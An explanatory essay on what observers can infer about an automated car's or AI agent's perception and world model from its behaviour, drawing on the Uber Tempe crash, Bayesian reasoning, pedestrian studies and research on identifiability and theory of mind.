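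His objection is a strong one, but the timing does not prove him right. An operator who spotted Herzberg as soon as the car left the curve would have had 1.9 seconds to respond by the NTSB's cautious figure, or 2.8 seconds by the calculation above. An operator as slow as the supervisors in the simulator would have responded too late in the first case and just in time in the second. The car also did not have to stop completely, because slowing it would have given Herzberg more time to get across.

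### What Uber changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash. It resumed on 20 December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. It also put a second person back in the car and installed a camera that sounded a chime when the person in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds.

The software now keeps an object's earlier positions when its classification changes, and it can predict that a pedestrian will cross away from a crosswalk. Uber phased out action suppression and let the system brake hard even when braking can only make a crash less severe. It also raised the jerk limit from 5 to 20 metres per second cubed, so the brakes need 0.35 seconds to reach a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared. Under the old limit they needed 1.4 seconds, longer than the 1.2 seconds left when the system identified the emergency. By a rough calculation,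 braking under the new rules from that moment would have cut the impact speed from 39 mph to about 23.

Uber reported no increase in false alarms after removing the delay. This is only mildly reassuring, because a short loop at 25 mph presents far fewer emergencies than the roads where Uber had tested before.

Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking now stay on while Uber's system drives. Uber had switched them off because the two sets of radar could interfere with each other, and because the brakes could not prioritise between competing commands. Volvo simulated the crash 20 times with its system active, varying how Herzberg walked. The simulated car avoided her in 17 runs and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, but Thatcham Research, a British test organisation, restaged the crash on a closed course with a standard Volvo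 and a moving dummy, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

When the NTSB asked for an assessment, Uber also replayed the sensor data from the crash through its September 2018 software. It reported that the new version correctly classified Herzberg as a pedestrian at about 88 metres, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, predicted that she would cross, and began braking more than 4 seconds before the impact. Uber said this would have prevented the crash. The result is plausible, but Uber ran the test itself on a case its engineers had already studied, and the software had changed in so many ways at once that nobody can tell which changes mattered most.

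The new software would also have made the car's motion more informative. To stop from that distance, the car would have had to brake at around 2.5 metres per second squared, about twice as hard as it did for the turn. An attentive operator would have felt this before Herzberg reached the through lanes and would have had about two seconds to take over if the braking faded.

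## How much does one observed action tell?

In Tempe, the car would have slowed for its planned turn even on an empty road, so its slowing was no evidence that it had perceived Herzberg. Most slowing is better evidence than that but is far from proof. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how much one action should change a supervisor's mind.

### Bayes' rule at the kerb

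The rule is simplest in terms of odds. A 90% chance that the car has detected the pedestrian is odds of 9 to 1. When the car slows, the driver should multiply those odds by the likelihood ratio:

odds of detection after the slowing = odds before × likelihood ratio

likelihood ratio = P(car slows | detected) / P(car slows | missed)

The vertical bar means "given that". A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, a higher ratio supports detection, and a ratio below 1 counts against it.

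Suppose the driver initially thinks there is a 90% chance that the car has detected the pedestrian, and the car slows for 95% of the pedestrians it detects. If the car has missed her, it may still slow for another reason. This happens 40% of the time near a planned turn and 2% of the time on an open road with no junction or traffic ahead.

Near the turn, the likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.40, or about 2.4, so the odds rise from 9:1 to about 21:1 and the chance of a miss falls only from 10% to about 4.5%. On the open road, the ratio is 0.95/0.02, or 47.5, so the odds rise from 9:1 to about 428:1 and the chance of a miss falls to about 0.2%.

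Counting pedestrians gives the same answer. Out of 1,000 pedestrians, the car detects 900 and slows for 855 of them, both near the turn and on the open road. Near the turn, it also slows beside 40 of the 100 it missed, so 40 of its 895 slowdowns there would mislead an observer into thinking it had detected the pedestrian. On the open road, only 2 of its 857 slowdowns would.

| | Near a planned turn | On an open road |
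|---|---|---|
| Chance of slowing if detected | 95% | 95% |
| Chance of slowing if missed | 40% | 2% |
| Chance of a miss before the car acts | 10% | 10% |
| Chance of a miss if it slows | 4.5% | 0.2% |
| Chance of a miss if it holds its speed | 57% | 69% |

The difference can change what the driver should do. Suppose there is an even chance that the pedestrian will step out, the car always stops for people it has detected, and a collision is 99 times as bad as braking unnecessarily. The driver should brake if the chance of a collision is above 1%. That chance is about 2.2% after the car slows near the turn, so the driver should brake. It is about 0.1% after the car slows on the open road, so the driver can leave the braking to the car.

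The starting odds also matter. If the car detects only 80% of pedestrians at night, the chance that it missed one is still 9.5% after it slows near the turn, about the same as the daytime chance before the car did anything.

A real driver doesn't know any of these figures. The hardest to learn from experience is how often the car slows when it has failed to detect a pedestrian, because drivers seldom find out about a failure that ends harmlessly. A reasonable substitute is how often the car slows at similar places when nobody is there, since a car that has completely failed to detect a pedestrian should behave as if she were absent.

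### When the car holds its speed

In the same example, a car that holds its speed has probably missed the pedestrian. On the open road, the likelihood ratio for holding speed is 0.05/0.98, or about 0.05, and the chance of a miss rises from 10% to 69%. Near the turn, it rises to 57%.

These numbers depend on the car slowing for nearly everyone it detects. Many cars will not, because they predict that a person at the kerb will wait there. Suppose the car slows for only 30% of the pedestrians it detects. On the open road, the ratio for holding speed becomes 0.70/0.98, or about 0.7, and the chance of a miss rises only from 10% to 13.5%, so a driver learns almost nothing when the car holds its speed. Slowing is still strong evidence of detection, with a ratio of 15.

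### Explaining away

Now suppose the driver doesn't know the route and thinks there is an even chance that the car is about to turn. If the car has missed the pedestrian, it will slow 21% of the time, the average of 40% and 2%. When it slows, the chance of a miss falls from 10% to 2.4%.

Then the indicator comes on, and the chance of a miss goes back up to 4.5%. The turn could explain the slowing, so the slowing is now weaker evidence that the car has detected anyone. This is called explaining away. Once an effect has occurred, evidence for one cause makes the other possible causes less likely. If the indicator had come on before the car slowed, it would not have changed the chance of a miss, because in this example the route is unrelated to whether the car detects people.

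Finding a second cause for the slowing does not show that the car has missed her. The chance that it has is 4.5%, still below the original 10%. At most, a second cause can remove all the reassurance the slowing gave, as it would if the car were approaching a red light and certain to slow whether or not it had detected her.

A car may also slow as a general precaution. *Towards Intelligible Human-Robot Interaction* (Chen, Huang and Chen, 2026) describes a planner that drives cautiously where a pedestrian might be hidden from its sensors. In simulation, it had significantly fewer collisions than reactive, rule-based and reinforcement-learning planners. A car using this planner may well slow beside a parked van because someone could be behind it, even if it has failed to detect the woman standing in front. Its slowing is therefore weaker evidence that it has detected a particular person.

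### Details that discriminate better

A driver who notices only that the car has slowed misses useful evidence. To help judge whether the car slowed for the pedestrian or for another reason, the driver can also consider when it started slowing, how hard it braked, whether it moved sideways and how it reacted when the pedestrian did something new.

The time at which the car starts to slow also helps show whether it has detected the pedestrian. If it started before she came into view, she cannot have caused it. In the invented example, a car that has missed her slows for the turn 40% of the time. If this slowing is equally likely to start in any of four seconds, it has a 10% chance of starting in the one second after she turns towards the road. If a car that has detected her starts to slow in that second 80% of the time, seeing it start then gives a likelihood ratio of 8 instead of 2.4, and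 the chance of a miss falls to about 1.4%.

How hard the car brakes also matters, because a car that is going to stop for someone has to lose speed fast enough. Tian, Tzigieras and colleagues (2023), in *Deceleration parameters as implicit communication signals for pedestrians' crossing decisions*, use a visual cue that captures this. An approaching car's image grows on the pedestrian's retina, and dividing the size of the image by its rate of growth gives τ (tau), approximately the time until the car arrives. The rate at which τ changes is

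τ̇ = ZD/v² − 1

where Z is the distance to the car, D its deceleration and v its speed. At constant speed τ̇ is −1, since the time to arrival shrinks by one second every second. The car needs a distance of v²/(2D) to stop. This is no more than Z exactly when ZD/v² is at least ½, which means that τ̇ is at least −½.

A person in the driver's seat can use the car's braking to judge whether it has detected a pedestrian. At 50 km/h and 40 metres from her crossing point, the car must brake at 2.4 metres per second squared or more to stop short of her. A car slowing for a junction well beyond her would normally brake more gently, so firm braking suggests that it is responding to her, unless there is a van ahead that could also be the cause. Gentle braking would not stop the car in time, but it is harder to interpret, because the car may have missed her or may have detected her and predicted that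 she will wait.

Sideways movement helps show what a car has perceived, because a speed limit or a stored map entry gives it no reason to shift in its lane. The robot navigation method in *Occlusion-Aware Crowd Navigation Using People as Sensors* (2022) uses both sideways movement and slowing. When someone walking ahead takes a detour, the robot can infer that another person it cannot see may be there. The direction of the shift is less reliable. A car may steer away from a pedestrian to pass safely, but Tian and colleagues cite research in which pedestrians understood a yielding car better when it moved closer to them.

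The strongest evidence that the car has detected the pedestrian is probably a response to a change in the hazard. If she steps forward and the car at once brakes harder, or she steps back and it speeds up, coincidence is a poor explanation. Suppose a car that has detected her responds like this 60% of the time and a car that has missed her does the same by chance 2% of the time, a ratio of 30. Combined with the original slowing near the turn, this response would cut the chance of a miss from 4.5% to under 0.2%. But the driver at the kerb has only about 0.9 seconds, and once the pedestrian has stepped forward it may be too late to wait for the car's response.

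Multiplying ratios like this is valid only if the clues are independent of each other given a detection, and also given a miss. Firm braking and a dipping bonnet both result from the same brake command, so a driver who counts them as separate evidence will be overconfident.

### How people read minds from movement

People often make this kind of inference about one another, and *Probabilistic Models for Agents' Beliefs and Decisions* (Milch and Koller, 2000) formalizes it. In its example, American analysts see Iraq buy anthrax and want to know whether the US vaccine against it works. Iraq may have tested the vaccine, so its purchase is evidence about the result. Since the analysts do not know whether Iraq ran the test, the model can include a separate variable for whether Iraq observed a result. The driver at the kerb is trying to infer a similar variable.

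In *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017) tested whether people's judgements follow Bayes' rule. They showed participants an animated student looking for lunch. He can see a Korean food truck, but he walks past it to look behind a building, finds a Lebanese truck there, and goes back to the Korean one. Most people conclude that he wanted Mexican food and had expected to find the Mexican truck behind the building, although no Mexican truck appears.

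The model assumes that the student sees whatever is in his line of sight, updates his beliefs accordingly, and usually takes an efficient route to what he wants. It then works backwards from his path to the combinations of percepts, beliefs and desires that would make that path likely.

In the first experiment, 16 people rated the beliefs and desires of characters in 73 such scenarios. The model's predictions correlated with their average ratings at 0.91 for desires and 0.78 for beliefs, where 1 is perfect agreement. A much simpler rule, based only on whether the character moved towards or away from each truck, did about as well on beliefs (0.77) but worse on desires (0.62). So the belief ratings alone do not show whether people were reasoning about minds or reacting to motion.

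The second experiment is closer to the supervisor's problem. Participants could not see where three food carts were and had to infer their locations from the path of a character who could see them. The 176 people included in the analysis judged 19 paths each. The full model correlated with their judgements at 0.91, compared with 0.61 for the simple motion rule. This is good evidence that people treat movement as a sign of what someone has seen. Extra movement did not always make them more certain. They were less sure after the longest path, in which the character doubled back repeatedly, than after a shorter one, because a cart might have been closed and more arrangements of the carts could explain the detours.

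These correlations measure how well the model predicts people's judgements, but people and the model could be wrong in the same ways. The model also assumes that anything in plain view gets noticed, which is fairly safe for a student looking at a food truck but dangerous for an automated car. Drivers who make this assumption will take it for granted that the car has detected a pedestrian in plain view, when they need to find out whether it has.

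A single choice can also have several different explanations. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) showed people an example of a man who takes the shortest route to a vegetarian café but stops at a doughnut shop on the way, although he could have gone to a closer branch of the same shop. He may not have known that the closer branch was open, he may have preferred the branch he chose, or he may have been heading for the café and given in to temptation.

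People favoured different explanations depending on what they already knew. In one experiment, the 120 participants knew that the character had accurate information and had seen him choose the café before. They rated temptation as the most plausible explanation for the doughnut visit, and avoiding temptation as the most plausible when a character took a long way round. In another experiment, participants had no such background. False beliefs and preferences were more popular explanations than temptation among the 31 people who explained the doughnut visit and the 40 who explained the long way round.

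A third group of 50 people saw the character choose the doughnut shop twice and the café once. Even so, 54% concluded that he preferred the café, close to the 59% probability that Evans and colleagues' model gave. A model that did not allow for temptation gave the opposite result.

Automated cars present the same difficulty. A car that passes close to a pedestrian without slowing may have failed to detect her, which is like having a false belief. Or it may have detected her but been designed to tolerate small gaps, which is more like having a preference. Some of this ambiguity would remain even with unlimited observations.

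### Is the car stopping for me?

Pedestrians judge approaching cars every day, and Tian and colleagues tested how well they do it. They put 30 people in a walk-in simulator and showed them a driverless car approaching at 25, 40 or 55 km/h from three or six seconds away. The car braked from the start, braked late and harder, or did not brake. The screen went blank at one of four points, and participants said whether the car was stopping for them or maintaining its speed, making 2,160 judgements in total.

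At first, people often mistook a slow car for a yielding one, even though it wasn't decelerating. When the car approached at a constant 25 km/h from six seconds away, nearly 90% of participants initially judged that it was stopping. From three seconds away, 65% did. They corrected themselves as the car came closer.

Participants recognised early, gentle braking more readily than late, hard braking. For a car starting at 55 km/h and six seconds away, the early braking was 1.3 metres per second squared from the outset, and the late braking was 3.1 after a delay of 3.4 seconds. Early braking was easier to recognise even when τ̇ was similar. Tian and colleagues think people build up evidence over time instead of relying on what they saw most recently, and they caution that researchers still dispute whether people use τ̇ at all.

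The same participants also had the chance to cross. When the car started six seconds away, many judged the gap and walked immediately, and the number who did so did not differ significantly between cars that braked and cars that did not. More of them crossed early in front of faster cars, even though they were less likely to think those cars were stopping. So a pedestrian who steps out may not have concluded that the car will yield.

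Tzigieras (2025), in *Cognitive Mechanisms of Behaviour Estimation*, tested three Bayesian models against the data on people's judgements. The first used only signs of deceleration, and it fitted the judgements poorly when the car kept a constant speed. The second assumed that pedestrians expect the driver or the car to do whatever is most beneficial, and it fitted poorly when the car had almost stopped. The third combined the two and matched average judgements almost perfectly, both in the first experiment and in a second that included new speeds and manoeuvres.

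This probably explains the 90%. In Bayesian terms, participants started with high odds that a slow, distant car would yield, and the first second or two gave them little reason to change their minds. A supervisor who expects the car to yield could make the same mistake by counting steady, moderate speed as confirmation. The supervisor also has to work out what the car is stopping for, which the stop alone does not establish.

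People may not realise how much they depend on motion. In *Eye Contact Between Pedestrians and Drivers* (AlAdawy, Glazer and colleagues, 2019), 66% of participants said they try to make eye contact with drivers before crossing. The researchers then ran two experiments, each with 180 people, using photographs of a car at distances of 5 to 30 metres in nine kinds of light. At 15 metres, participants said in 91% of responses that they could not see where the driver was looking. When participants did claim to see the driver's gaze, they were right only about 60% of the time, little better than the 50% expected by chance.

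Before the experiments, 79% of participants believed that pedestrians can see through a windscreen and make eye contact, and afterwards 53% did. Still photographs may understate what people can see on a real street, but the gap is large. AlAdawy and colleagues suggest that a pedestrian looks at the windscreen, the car slows, and the pedestrian thinks the look made it slow. If so, people can feel sure that a driver has seen them when their only evidence is that the car slowed.

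### Another driver's brakes as a sensor

Engineers use the same inference to find people a car's own sensors can't detect. If the car in the next lane brakes sharply before a crossing, there may be a pedestrian in front of it. In *People as Sensors*, Afolabi, Driggs-Campbell and colleagues (2017) learned how likely drivers are to take each action when someone is at a given place, then used Bayes' rule to turn an observed action into a map of where a hidden person might be.

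The first test took place in a driving simulator. Five people drove towards a crossing a total of 1,440 times, keeping to a steady 10 to 15 mph if possible. In half of the trials, a pedestrian appeared from behind a bus stop. Using the drivers' actions reduced the map's average error score from 1.085 to 0.169.

The method did less well on real streets. Afolabi and colleagues tested their model on 346 video clips of drivers meeting pedestrians. Before taking the driver's action into account, the model assigned a probability of 0.064 to the pedestrian's true position.

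| What the driver was doing | Probability at the true position | Compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| Moving fast | 0.002 | 0.04 times |
| Moving slowly | 0.027 | 0.43 times |
| Accelerating | 0.067 | 1.05 times |
| Decelerating | 0.080 | 1.24 times |
| Stopped | 0.257 | 4.04 times |

Deceleration made the pedestrian's true position only about a quarter more probable, while a complete stop made it four times as probable. When the driver was moving fast, the model gave the true position almost no probability. Afolabi and colleagues attribute this partly to having few examples of steady driving, and note that constant speed is uninformative without more context.

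The figures in the last column compare the probability of the action when a pedestrian is at that spot with its average probability across all the spots where she might be. They are not quite likelihood ratios, because they measure how well the action locates a pedestrian rather than how strongly it indicates that one is present. They still fit the example at the kerb. Drivers in the simulator had been told to hold their speed and had little reason to slow except for a pedestrian, whereas drivers in real traffic slow for many reasons.

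Later methods deal with this ambiguity by considering several explanations. *Multi-Agent Variational Occlusion Inference Using People as Sensors* (Itkina, Mun et al., 2021) describes a model trained on real traffic at a junction without signals. The model takes one second of a driver's movement and produces several possible maps of the road ahead of that driver, each with a probability. If the driver is slowing, the two most likely maps both show something in the way. If the driver is moving at constant speed, the model may give almost equal probability to an empty road and a line of traffic. The most likely map classified 60% of map squares correctly, and the best of the top three classified 76% correctly.

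The model can also combine evidence from several drivers. In one scene, four visible drivers had stopped for a car hidden from view, and the model correctly inferred that the hidden area was occupied. This works well when each driver provides separate evidence. If one driver had stopped only because the driver in front had, counting both would overstate the evidence for a hidden car.

Rothenhäusler, Mazzola and colleagues (2026), in *Don't double it*, point out that a driver who slows may be reacting to a pedestrian, congestion or a parking space. They tested a newer model on the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a large collection of recorded traffic, and compared it with another recent model, SceneInformer. They scored both on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For the most hidden road users, and allowing errors of up to two metres, SceneInformer scored 0.18 and the new model 0.28,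 or 0.31 when they did not also train it to predict paths. This is a real improvement, but the new model's scores are still much closer to guessing than to perfect.

SceneInformer also shows that when a detector's target is rare, most of its flags can be wrong even if it scores well on other measures. At settings that gave it high scores both for finding occupied points and for clearing empty ones, fewer than 2 in 100 of the points it marked as occupied really were. This can happen if, for example, 1 point in 1,000 is occupied and a model flags 90% of the occupied points and 5% of the empty ones. A flag then has a likelihood ratio of 18, but the starting odds are 999 to 1 against the point being occupied, so only about 1.8% of the flags are correct.

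Some of the models' success comes from memory rather than inference from other drivers' behavior, since they can estimate the current position of a car that has recently passed out of sight. In one scene that Rothenhäusler and colleagues present, both models kept track of such a car but missed a second hidden car they had never observed.

All these methods were designed to learn from human drivers, who usually brake for something real. If the car ahead is automated, its braking may be a false alarm, and a following car that treats the braking as evidence of a hidden pedestrian could also brake unnecessarily.

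## Can longer observation reveal what a system perceives?

A driver at the kerb has to judge the car from one action, but someone who takes the same car to work every day sees thousands. More actions help as long as each provides some evidence. Suppose the car is 1.2 times as likely to slow near a pedestrian if its detector works well as if it works badly. One slowing is very weak evidence that the detector works well, but twenty independent ones give a combined likelihood ratio of about 38. If the ratio for each slowing is exactly 1, no number of them provides any evidence about the detector.

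### Too few observations, or the wrong kind

Statisticians call an internal state identifiable if unlimited observations of the available kind would determine it uniquely. If two internal states produce the same behaviour in every situation the observer sees, watching for longer will not distinguish them.

Take a car that slows for 60% of the pedestrians it passes at the kerb, and assume it never slows for people it has missed. Then

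share it slows for = share it detects × share of detected people its planner slows for

A car that slows for 60% of pedestrians may detect only those 60% and miss the rest, or it may detect everyone and predict that the other 40% will wait. After 100 pedestrians, the driver knows the overall share the car slows for to within about 10 percentage points, and after 10,000 to within about one. But the driver is still no closer to knowing what share of pedestrians the car detects, or what share of those it detects it slows for.

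*LLM-IDEA* (2026), which tests how well AI agents discover the laws of simulated universes, creates the same ambiguity on purpose. Two hidden properties affect the simulated bodies only through their product, so agents cannot recover either one from a single configuration. They can get the missing information by observing how the product varies across several systems that obey the same law but have different hidden properties. A commuter who drives the same streets at the same hour observes something close to a single configuration.

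### Aims and errors

The ambiguity gets worse when the observer is also unsure what the system is for. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) gives the example of a delivery drone that sets a pizza down in traffic because its map mislabels a highway as the destination. An observer at the roadside could equally conclude that the drone's task was to block the highway.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that this kind of ambiguity has no limit. They model behaviour using two parts, the agent's aims and its decision method. The aims are a reward function R, which scores each action in each situation. The decision method p turns those aims into actions and contains all the agent's biases and mistakes, so it would include a failure to detect a pedestrian. (They call p a planner, but it covers much more than the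 planner in a car.) The observer sees only the resulting behaviour, p(R). For any behaviour and any aims, some decision method connects the two, because one possible method ignores the aims and always produces the observed behaviour.

If a car brakes for every pedestrian, the obvious explanation is that it aims to avoid people and does so well. In principle, it could also aim to hit them and get every decision backwards, or have no aims and brake by rote. All three explanations fit everything the car has done and will do. Armstrong and Mindermann assume an observer who already knows all of the agent's behaviour, so more data cannot help. They contrast this with a milder ambiguity, in which several aims fit an agent that makes no mistakes. An observer can resolve that ambiguity by watching the agent in enough different environments.

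Preferring the simplest explanation may not single out the right one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. The perverse account of the car is hardly any longer than the sensible one, because it only reverses two signs. The account in which the car brakes by rote is probably shorter than either, since it leaves out the aims. This part of the argument is not fully rigorous, because program length depends on the programming language, and Armstrong and Mindermann accept that a contrived language could favour the right answer.

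They conclude that an observer must make assumptions about aims or mistakes that behaviour alone cannot justify. Supervisors can safely assume that carmakers do not design cars to hit people, which rules out the explanation that a car is trying to do so. But a supervisor seldom knows how small a gap the maker considers acceptable, and so cannot tell whether a close pass was a mistake.

### Predicting behaviour in a new situation

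Suppose the observer does know the system's aim, and the system pursues it without mistakes. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, ask what past behaviour reveals about the system's choices in a situation where nobody has seen it act. They represent its world model as a structural causal model, a set of equations for how each variable depends on the others and on unrecorded influences. The system chooses the decision with the highest expected score in this model. They define its "beliefs" as the probabilities the model yields, without claiming anything about how the machine works inside.

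The main assumption is that the system is grounded in its environment, meaning that its model gives the correct probabilities for what will follow there from every decision open to it. If a car is grounded on its home streets, its model gives accurate probabilities for what happens when it brakes for a pedestrian and when it drives on.

Bellot and colleagues call a system weakly predictable in a new situation if the observer can rule out at least one decision because it is worse than some alternative in every model that fits the observations. The system is strongly predictable if the observer can rule out all decisions but one. Weak predictability can be enough for safety. If a car could brake, swerve or drive on, its supervisor would mainly want to rule out driving on.

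Their medical example shows how even weak predictability can fail. An AI system chooses between treatments 0 and 1, and the result also depends on the patient's blood pressure, coded as 0 or 1. There are five equally common types of patient, who differ in ways nobody has recorded. Each pair in the table gives the result of treatment 0 first, then treatment 1.

| Patient type | Usual blood pressure | Usual results, both models | Model A, blood pressure fixed at 1 | Model B, blood pressure fixed at 1 |
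|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Bad, good | Bad, good | Bad, good |
| 2 | 0 | Bad, good | Bad, bad | Good, bad |
| 3 | 0 | Good, bad | Bad, good | Good, bad |
| 4 | 1 | Good, good | Good, good | Good, good |
| 5 | 0 | Bad, bad | Bad, good | Good, bad |
| Share with good results | | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.8, 0.4 |

With ordinary patients, the two models make all the same predictions. A system with either model would prefer treatment 1, and no record of treatments, blood pressures and results could show which model it had.

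Then the system starts treating patients who also take a second drug, which fixes their blood pressure at 1. Nothing changes for types 1 and 4, whose blood pressure was already 1. Nobody has observed the other three types at that blood pressure, so the models can make different predictions for them. Under model A, the success rate is 0.2 for treatment 0 and 0.8 for treatment 1, so a system with this model chooses treatment 1. Under model B, the rates are 0.8 for treatment 0 and 0.4 for treatment 1, so a system with that model chooses treatment 0.

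Theorem 1 in the paper states exactly when an observer can rule a decision out. In this simple case, the observer can be sure that the system will reject treatment e in favour of treatment d only if

P(blood pressure 1 and good result, under d) + P(blood pressure 1 and bad result, under e) > 1

The observer knows how patients fare if their blood pressure is already 1. For everyone else, the system's model might predict that d always fails and e always works, and d must still do better than e overall. In the example, the sum is 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6 for ruling out treatment 0, and 0.2 + 0 = 0.2 for ruling out treatment 1. Only 40% of patients have a blood pressure of 1, so the sum could not exceed 0.8, however good one treatment was and bad the other. If the treatment does not affect blood pressure, more than half of the observed patients must already be in the new condition before the observer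 can rule anything out.

A driver who has watched a car cope well on unlit country lanes has little basis for predicting how it will cope in a city during a power cut, because darkened city streets differ from the lanes in traffic, parked cars and much else.

Bellot and colleagues also show that observing the system in several environments, with some variables fixed by experiment, can tighten the limits. An observer who knows only that something will change, and not how, can rule nothing out. Small errors in the system's beliefs loosen the limits somewhat. In the medical example, the two sums fall short of 1 by 0.4 and 0.8, but the shortfalls grew to about 0.55 and 0.88 when Bellot and colleagues let the system's probabilities differ slightly from the true ones.

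The theorem assumes grounding, which is exactly what the driver at the kerb doubts. A car that misses pedestrians on familiar streets is not grounded there, so its supervisor is worse off than the theorem suggests. In another respect the theorem is strict, because it covers every model that fits the data, including bizarre ones that ordinary training might never produce. Knowing something about the causes at work can also narrow the range of models. A supervisor may therefore still be able to make a good guess where the theorem offers no guarantee.

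### Beliefs about harm and fairness

Behaviour reveals even less about what a system's model implies would have happened under a different action. Bellot and colleagues define a treatment as harming a patient if she would have done better with the other one. In the medical example, treatment 0 works for 40% of ordinary patients and treatment 1 fails for 40%. These two groups could be the same people or have nobody in common, so behaviour only narrows the share of patients that the system's model counts as harmed by treatment 1 to between 0 and 40%.

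Behaviour does not reveal whether a decision is fair according to the system's model. Bellot and colleagues define a decision as fair if a person would have fared equally well as a member of another group, defined by gender or race for example. Suppose a treatment works for 60% of women. The system's model could imply any success rate from 0 to 100% for the same women had they been men, so the gap could be anywhere from −60 to +40 percentage points. Whatever the observed success rate, this range includes zero, so an observer can never establish that the decision is unfair according to the model. The range is also always 100 points wide, so the observer can never establish that the decision is even roughly fair according to the model.

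A supervisor who wonders whether a car braked "knowing" that it would otherwise have hit someone is asking a question of the same kind.

### Recovering a world model by setting goals

An observer who can choose the system's goals can infer much more from its behavior. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that such an observer can reconstruct how an environment works from a capable agent's choices alone.

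One method offers the agent a series of either-or goals. Imagine a robot whose gripper picks up a cup on 70% of attempts, a rate unknown to the tester. The tester asks the robot either to press a green button and then succeed in at most k of ten attempts, or to press a red button and then succeed in more than k. A competent robot presses the button for the more likely outcome. When k is 6 it presses red, because the chance of more than six successes is 65%. When k is 7 it presses green, because the chance of seven or fewer is 62%. The tester sees only which button the robot presses, but can infer from this switch that the success rate is around 70%. By repeating this for every action in every state, the tester can build a complete table of how likely each action is to lead to each outcome.

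The proof requires a lot of the agent and its environment. The environment must have a finite number of states, each reachable from every other, and its rules must not change. The agent must observe the state fully and act without randomness. It must also succeed at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent, where δ is its failure rate, on goals with up to n steps. The error in the recovered probability P is then at most

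√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For a perfect agent and a P of one half, goals of 51 steps reduce the error to 0.1, and goals of about 5,000 steps reduce it to 0.01. If an agent has half the best possible success rate, the goals must be roughly twice as long to reach the same error. If the agent is competent only at goals it can reach with its next action, the tester can learn nothing about the environment from the agent's choices.

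Richens and colleagues tested the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violated the proof's assumptions, but the average error was still low and fell as the agents became competent at longer goals.

In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that no realistic agent is competent everywhere, so a tester should certify the agent's model one piece at a time. They construct goals whose best possible success rate depends on a single transition, such as whether an action in a particular state leads to a particular result. An agent that does well on these goals must have that transition roughly right, even if it is wrong about others. For a perfect agent and goals of 50 steps, their formula gives an error of about 0.01, compared with about 0.1 from the formula of Richens and colleagues. But the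 procedure checks each estimate against the true probability, which the tester must already know. Lu and colleagues also prove that, outside the certified pieces, any model built from the agent's behaviour must differ from the real environment.

A driver can do none of this. A driver-assistance system accepts a set speed, a following distance and perhaps a destination, and nobody can give it goals about pedestrians and wait for it to press a button. Even with such access, the method of Richens and colleagues would recover how the environment changes in response to actions, not what the agent perceives. They assume that the agent observes the environment's current state perfectly, which for a car would mean assuming that it had detected everyone on the street.

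*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes that assumption and also allows the agent to act partly at random. The tester can still recover the environment's probabilities, even if every state looks the same to the agent. Cifuentes, who finds this counterintuitive, explains that the agent can satisfy these goals by moving at random after its first choice, so it needs to know the odds but not where it is. It can also achieve a goal without registering that it has. If the goals referred to the agent's observations instead of the true states, even a perfect agent would not need to know how the underlying world worked. A tester could therefore show that a system knows how often pedestrians step out without learning whether it has detected a particular pedestrian.

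### Why the two results are compatible

The two 2025 papers that Richens, Bellot and Everitt worked on seem at first to contradict each other, because one recovers a world model from behaviour and the other proves that behaviour does not fully determine the model.

The difference lies partly in what the observer already knows. Richens and colleagues say that an observer who knows any two of the environment, the goal and the behaviour can work out the third. Their tester sets the goal, sees the behaviour and works out the environment. They also assume that the agent is competent. Armstrong and Mindermann say every observer needs an assumption of this sort about the agent's mistakes.

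The papers also ask different questions. The tester recovers the effects of each action in an unchanged environment. Bellot and colleagues give their observer that information from the start, because a grounded system's beliefs about those effects are correct. They then ask what the system will do after somebody changes the environment, which the observer can't determine from the effects of the system's usual actions. Richens and colleagues make the same point with two variables that always change together. An agent can reach every goal without a model of which one causes the other, as long as nobody alters one of them directly.

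*What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) finds a similar limit under weaker assumptions. It assumes only that agents are competent on average, and it allows them to act at random. A tester can recover the effects of interventions from such agents, but not what would have happened in a particular past case if something had been different. The paper also notes that no theorem of this type can prove that an agent must distinguish between states that its goals never test.

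### Programs that infer what an agent can see

Researchers have also trained programs to infer perception directly from behaviour. *Machine Theory of Mind* (Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues, 2018) describes an early example, ToMnet, a neural network trained to observe simulated agents moving around a small grid. Each agent had to reach a marked square and then collect its preferred object. Some agents were blind, while others could see a square window around themselves, from 3×3 to 9×9 cells. ToMnet received no information about an agent's window and had to rely on the agent's movements in earlier episodes.

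The main experiment adapted a test that psychologists use with children, in which somebody moves an object while its owner is away. As the agent reached the marked square, the objects sometimes swapped places. The agent became much less likely to go back to where its preferred object had been if the swap happened within its view, but went back as before if the swap happened out of view. ToMnet's input showed the whole grid, including every swap, yet it correctly predicted that agents would act on outdated information about changes they could not see. However, its predictions marked the edge of the agents' vision less sharply than they should have.

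Rabinowitz and colleagues then trained the agents to report each object's location, and trained ToMnet to predict those reports from the agents' movements alone. ToMnet captured the main pattern, which was that agents with smaller windows reported false locations more often.

ToMnet easily distinguished blind agents from those with a 3×3 window, but it barely separated those with a 7×7 window from those with a 9×9 window. Rabinowitz and colleagues suggest that past behaviour contained little to distinguish the latter two groups, or that distinguishing them would have done little to improve ToMnet's predictions. Cars may present the same difficulty. If one car detects pedestrians at 60 metres and another at 90, but neither needs to respond until 40, they will drive alike. ToMnet also could not infer which object a blind agent preferred, because an agent that cannot see the objects cannot show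 a preference.

ToMnet had advantages a supervisor lacks. It was given the entire grid, whereas a driver can miss things the car has detected. It also learned from the agents' own reports of their beliefs, and Rabinowitz and colleagues doubt that this would work outside the laboratory.

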